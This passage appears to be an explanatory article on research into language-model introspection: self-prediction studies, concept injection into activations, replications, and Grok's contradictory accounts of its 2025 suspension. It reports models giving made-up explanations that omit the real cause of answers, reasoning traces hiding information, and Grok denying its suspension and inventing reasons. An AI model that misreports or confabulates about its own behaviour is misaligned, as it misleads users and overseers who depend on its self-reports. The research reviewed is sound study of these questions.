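Fine-tuning also changed the behaviour that the models were learning to describe. After training, Qwen2.5-72B's predictions correlated more strongly with its old behaviour (0.95) than with its new behaviour (0.85), so it was partly describing how it behaved before training. This didn't happen with Llama 3.3, which changed more but whose predictions correlated more strongly with its new behaviour (0.93) than with its old behaviour (0.74).

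The study was also limited to public tests and low reasoning settings. Blandfort and Pawar couldn't tell whether a model had recognized that it was being tested, or fully separate a model's ignorance from deliberate misreporting. The safest models often showed no misbehaviour, which left no pattern to predict. Three of the thirteen results specified in advance did not hold on the final test data, though the main comparison between "you" and "AI agents in general" did.

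### Evidence of real self-knowledge

Some earlier experiments gave more positive results. In 2024, Binder and colleagues trained one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations and a second model on records of the first one's behaviour. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, the first model predicted its own behaviour more accurately than the second did. This suggests it used information that its past behaviour didn't reveal.

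Other researchers have questioned what that information was. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, point out that the model could simulate its answer to the hypothetical question and describe the result. To do this, the model needs access to its own network, but it doesn't need to observe that network at work. Song and colleagues offered another explanation, that a model predicts similar models well, and no model is more similar to it than itself.

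Blandfort and Pawar repeated this kind of training with questions about the model's next reply, such as what its second word would be. Llama 3.3's accuracy rose from 46% to 74%, while its score for predicting its general behaviour hardly changed (+0.18 to +0.19). They hypothesise that the network already computes something about its next reply while it reads the question, so training only has to teach it to report that information. Under this hypothesis, no single calculation represents general behaviour such as how often the model gives in to users across hundreds of conversations.

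Models can also describe some tendencies acquired in training. Lindsey (2025) recounts in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* that Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models to make risky choices. When asked about their attitude to choosing between lotteries, the models described themselves as risk-seeking. Plunkett and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to weigh the features of different options according to randomly chosen numbers, and the models could report those numbers fairly accurately without seeing their own choices.

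General knowledge about AI assistants can't easily explain these results, because the researchers chose the tendencies themselves. But the models may have stored a description of the tendency during training, rather than observing it when asked. Training toward risk could also shift a model's choices and its self-description in the same direction. The results needn't conflict with those of Blandfort and Pawar, who asked about ordinary behaviour and how it varies between situations. A model may be able to report that it favours risk without being able to predict which lotteries it is most likely to choose.

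### Injecting a concept into the network

To test introspection directly, researchers need to know what is happening inside the model so they can check its report. Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, solved this problem by changing the model's internal state. As a model processes text, each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes information to the next layer. Lindsey's method, called concept injection, works as follows for the concept "bread".

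1. The researcher gives the model the request "Tell me about bread" and records the activations just before the reply.
2. The researcher subtracts the average activations for the same request about other words. The remaining list of numbers, or vector, represents bread.
3. In a new conversation, the researcher explains that some trials will include an injected "thought" and others won't.
4. While the model processes the question and writes its reply, software adds the vector to the activations of one layer. If h is the original list of activations, v the vector and α the chosen strength, the new activations are h + αv.
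5. The researcher asks whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what it is about.

Injecting "bread" activations into a model tends to make it write about bread, and the model could then infer from its own text that something is odd. Lindsey therefore counted a trial as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and then named the concept correctly.

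Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. None of the released Claude models in the experiment reported an injected thought in 100 trials without one, though this is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%. Injection didn't make Opus 4.1 more likely to say yes to unrelated questions, so a general tendency to agree can't explain the result.

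The ability was fragile. If the injection was too weak, the model often didn't notice it, and if it was too strong, the model started writing nonsense or behaved as if the concept were real. After a strong injection of "dust", for example, it reported seeing a speck of dust. When Lindsey asked "Are you experiencing anything unusual?" without explaining the experiment, 2 of 50 replies suggested introspection. Lindsey warns that the model may have invented the details it added, such as how a thought "felt".

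Opus 4.1 is an old model that Anthropic has withdrawn from developers, and newer models may do better or worse. Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 did best in Lindsey's tests of introspection, but among the other Claude models, the more capable ones were not reliably better.

### Replications and criticism

In 2026 several groups tried similar experiments on open models, whose activations any researcher can change. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) tested two very large models with 821 concepts. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) looked for the parts of the network that make detection possible, mainly in Google's Gemma 3 27B. The table gives detection rates for trials with an injection and false alarms for trials without one.

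| Study and model | Reported an injection | Also named the concept | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey: Claude Opus 4.1 | – | About 20% | 0 of 100 |
| Lederman and Mahowald: Qwen3-235B | 54% | 14% | 0 of 30 |
| Lederman and Mahowald: Llama 3.1 405B | 32% | 13% | 0 of 50 |
| *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*: Gemma 3 27B | 11% | 5% | 0% |
| The same Gemma model with its refusal mechanism removed | 64% | 24% | 7% |

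The rates for the two largest models come from the best layer for each measure and exclude incoherent replies. Noticing an injection was much easier for these models than identifying it. When Qwen named a wrong concept, it said "apple" 75% of the time. If it had partly recognized the concept, its wrong guesses should have resembled the right answer. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the model detected something unusual and then guessed what it was.

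Some of those detections may also be false. At one of the better settings, Qwen under injection said 29% of the time that it felt as if it had hands, and 16% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported an injected thought more often than either, so some of the detection seems real, but less than the raw rates suggest.

Training can both create this ability and hide it. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports that Gemma, before it was trained to act as an assistant, claimed to detect an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. Assistant training stopped the false alarms but also taught the model to deny having thoughts. Removing the mechanism behind its refusals raised detection from 11% to 64%.

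How much a 7% false-alarm rate matters depends on how rare the event is. About 90% of that model's positive reports are right if half of all trials include an injection, but only about 8% are right if one in 100 does. Most reports of a rare internal fault would therefore be false alarms, even from a model this sensitive.

The prompt also makes a big difference. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected a concept into an earlier part of the conversation and removed it before asking about it. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B gave "yes" a probability of 0.3%. When they added a document explaining how a model might detect such an injection, the probability rose to 39.9%, compared with 0.8% when there was no injection. But the same document made Llama 3.3 70B less accurate. A different prompt may therefore change a model's answer without making the answer more reliable.

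Singh and colleagues question whether the models detect the injection. In Lindsey's experiment, every trial with an injection was also unusual, so a model that only detected something unusual would give the same answers. Singh's team added trials in which the text pushed the model toward a concept, without injecting anything into its activations. Four open models often reported these as injections, even when instructed to distinguish the two. The team couldn't test Opus 4.1 this way because researchers outside Anthropic have no access to its activations.

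*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) reports the clearest negative result, based on over 78,000 measurements of eight smaller open models. Ferrara changed the networks in several ways, asked the models whether anything had changed, and compared their answers with those from unchanged runs. The main measure was the chance that a randomly chosen changed run would get a higher detection score than an unchanged one. It was 0.5007, where 0.5 is pure guessing.

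The models had the information but didn't put it into words. In two of them, a simple classifier that read the activations could tell changed runs from unchanged ones 75% and 96% of the time. But a model that Ferrara had trained to report such changes did so almost perfectly. One model without this training always gave the same yes-or-no answer, but stated less confidence when its network had been altered. Ferrara's largest model had 15 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest in the other studies, so the result may not apply to leading assistants.

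These experiments don't contradict *Strangers to Themselves*, because they measure a different ability. Concept injection tests whether a model can report a single event in its current computation, while *Strangers to Themselves* tested whether a model can describe accurately how it behaves across many situations. A model that always detected an injected "bread" could still be wrong about how often it gives in to users. The second ability is much more relevant when people ask an assistant how it will behave.

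### Explaining an earlier answer

An assistant may justify an answer with reasons that didn't cause it. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a 2023 experiment in which Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice examples where the right answer always came first. The models picked up the pattern and favoured the first option in new questions. When asked to explain their choices, they generally cited the question's content and didn't mention the pattern.

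Reasoning that a model writes before its answer can similarly omit things that influenced the answer, but it can also contain useful information that the answer leaves out. Ferrara cites research on the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, whose reasoning included politically sensitive information that its final answers omitted.

One of Lindsey's experiments tested a model's explanations of words whose true cause the researcher knew. Lindsey showed Claude Opus 4.1 a sentence, asked for the first word that came to mind, and replaced its reply with an unrelated word such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say this, the model usually said, correctly, that it was an accident.

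Lindsey then repeated the test but injected the "bread" vector into the activations for the sentence, before the planted reply. The model more often accepted "bread" as intentional and gave a reason why the word had come to mind. Injecting a different concept, or injecting "bread" after the reply, didn't have this effect. Whether the model accepted the word as intentional therefore depended on its earlier internal state, which is some evidence of introspection. But the reason it gave was made up, since Lindsey had planted the word.

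In ordinary use, nobody knows the true cause of a model's answer, so a user can't tell which parts of its explanation reflect the model's state and which it made up. The user can still check whether the reasons are good. If an assistant says it recommended a laptop for its battery life, the user can look up the battery life, even if something else caused the recommendation.

### Grok and its suspension

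Some explanations concern events outside the model, such as Grok's suspension from X on 11 August 2025, after the chatbot accused Israel and the United States of genocide in Gaza. Gizmodo reports that the suspension lasted less than thirty minutes, according to users. Grok told one user that the suspension had not happened and described itself as "fully operational and unsuspended on X".

Grok gave others several different reasons for the suspension, including technical bugs, X's rules on hateful conduct, and incorrect answers that users had flagged, according to an AFP report in Hürriyet Daily News. It told an AFP reporter that a July update had loosened its filters and led it to speak more bluntly about Gaza, and that "Musk and xAI are censoring me". Musk called the suspension "just a dumb error" and said that Grok didn't know why it had happened.

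Musk had an interest in playing down the incident, and X gave no official explanation at the time, so his statement doesn't establish why Grok's account was suspended. But he was probably right that Grok lacked this information. People or software at X suspended the account, and nothing in Grok's network would have recorded the reason. It could have reached Grok only through its input, for example in a post by someone at the company. Without that, Grok's explanations were guesses, though one of them may have been correct.

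The accusation of censorship was the most striking answer because it sounded like an insider speaking out. An employee who speaks out can be credible because they have seen something firsthand. Grok had no such access, so its apparent willingness to criticize its owner didn't make the accusation more credible.

### Why introspection can't supply a price

Most product questions have the same problem as the question about Grok's suspension. Anthropic's decision on 10 August 2026 to cancel the planned price rise for Claude Sonnet 5 changed nothing inside the model. Given the same input, the model would have been as likely to give any particular answer the day after as the day before.

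One of Lindsey's conditions for introspection is that a model's report about itself would change if the thing it describes were different. Lindsey gives the example of a model that fails this condition when it correctly calls itself a transformer, the type of network behind most chatbots. It says so because its maker trained it to, not because it examined its own structure.

The argument applies less well to some questions about what the assistant can do. Its skill at translation depends on the network, so better self-knowledge could help it judge that skill. To answer questions about its tools, however, the assistant reads their descriptions in the input. Those descriptions affect its activations, but another model given the same descriptions could answer just as well.

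| Question | Where the answer is | What perfect introspection would add |
|---|---|---|
| What does this plan cost today? | The company's price list | Nothing |
| Is web search connected in this chat? | The software and the tool descriptions | Nothing beyond what the descriptions contain |
| When will the next model come out? | The company's plans | Nothing, unless the model already has them in its training or input |
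| How well can you translate Finnish? | The network's performance on Finnish texts | Possibly a better estimate |
| Did you remember that price or read it here? | The processing that produced the answer | The answer |

None of these experiments asked about prices or features, so the argument rests on how networks work. *Strangers to Themselves* offers some indirect support. Even for questions about the models' own behaviour, predictions improved when the researchers supplied relevant information, but not when the question was about "you". A price has no connection to the network, so there is even less reason to expect the model to have an advantage there.

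Introspection could still help with the last question in the table. An assistant that could reliably identify whether a price came from training or from a page it had just opened could warn users when the figure might be old, though introspection would not reveal whether the price had changed.
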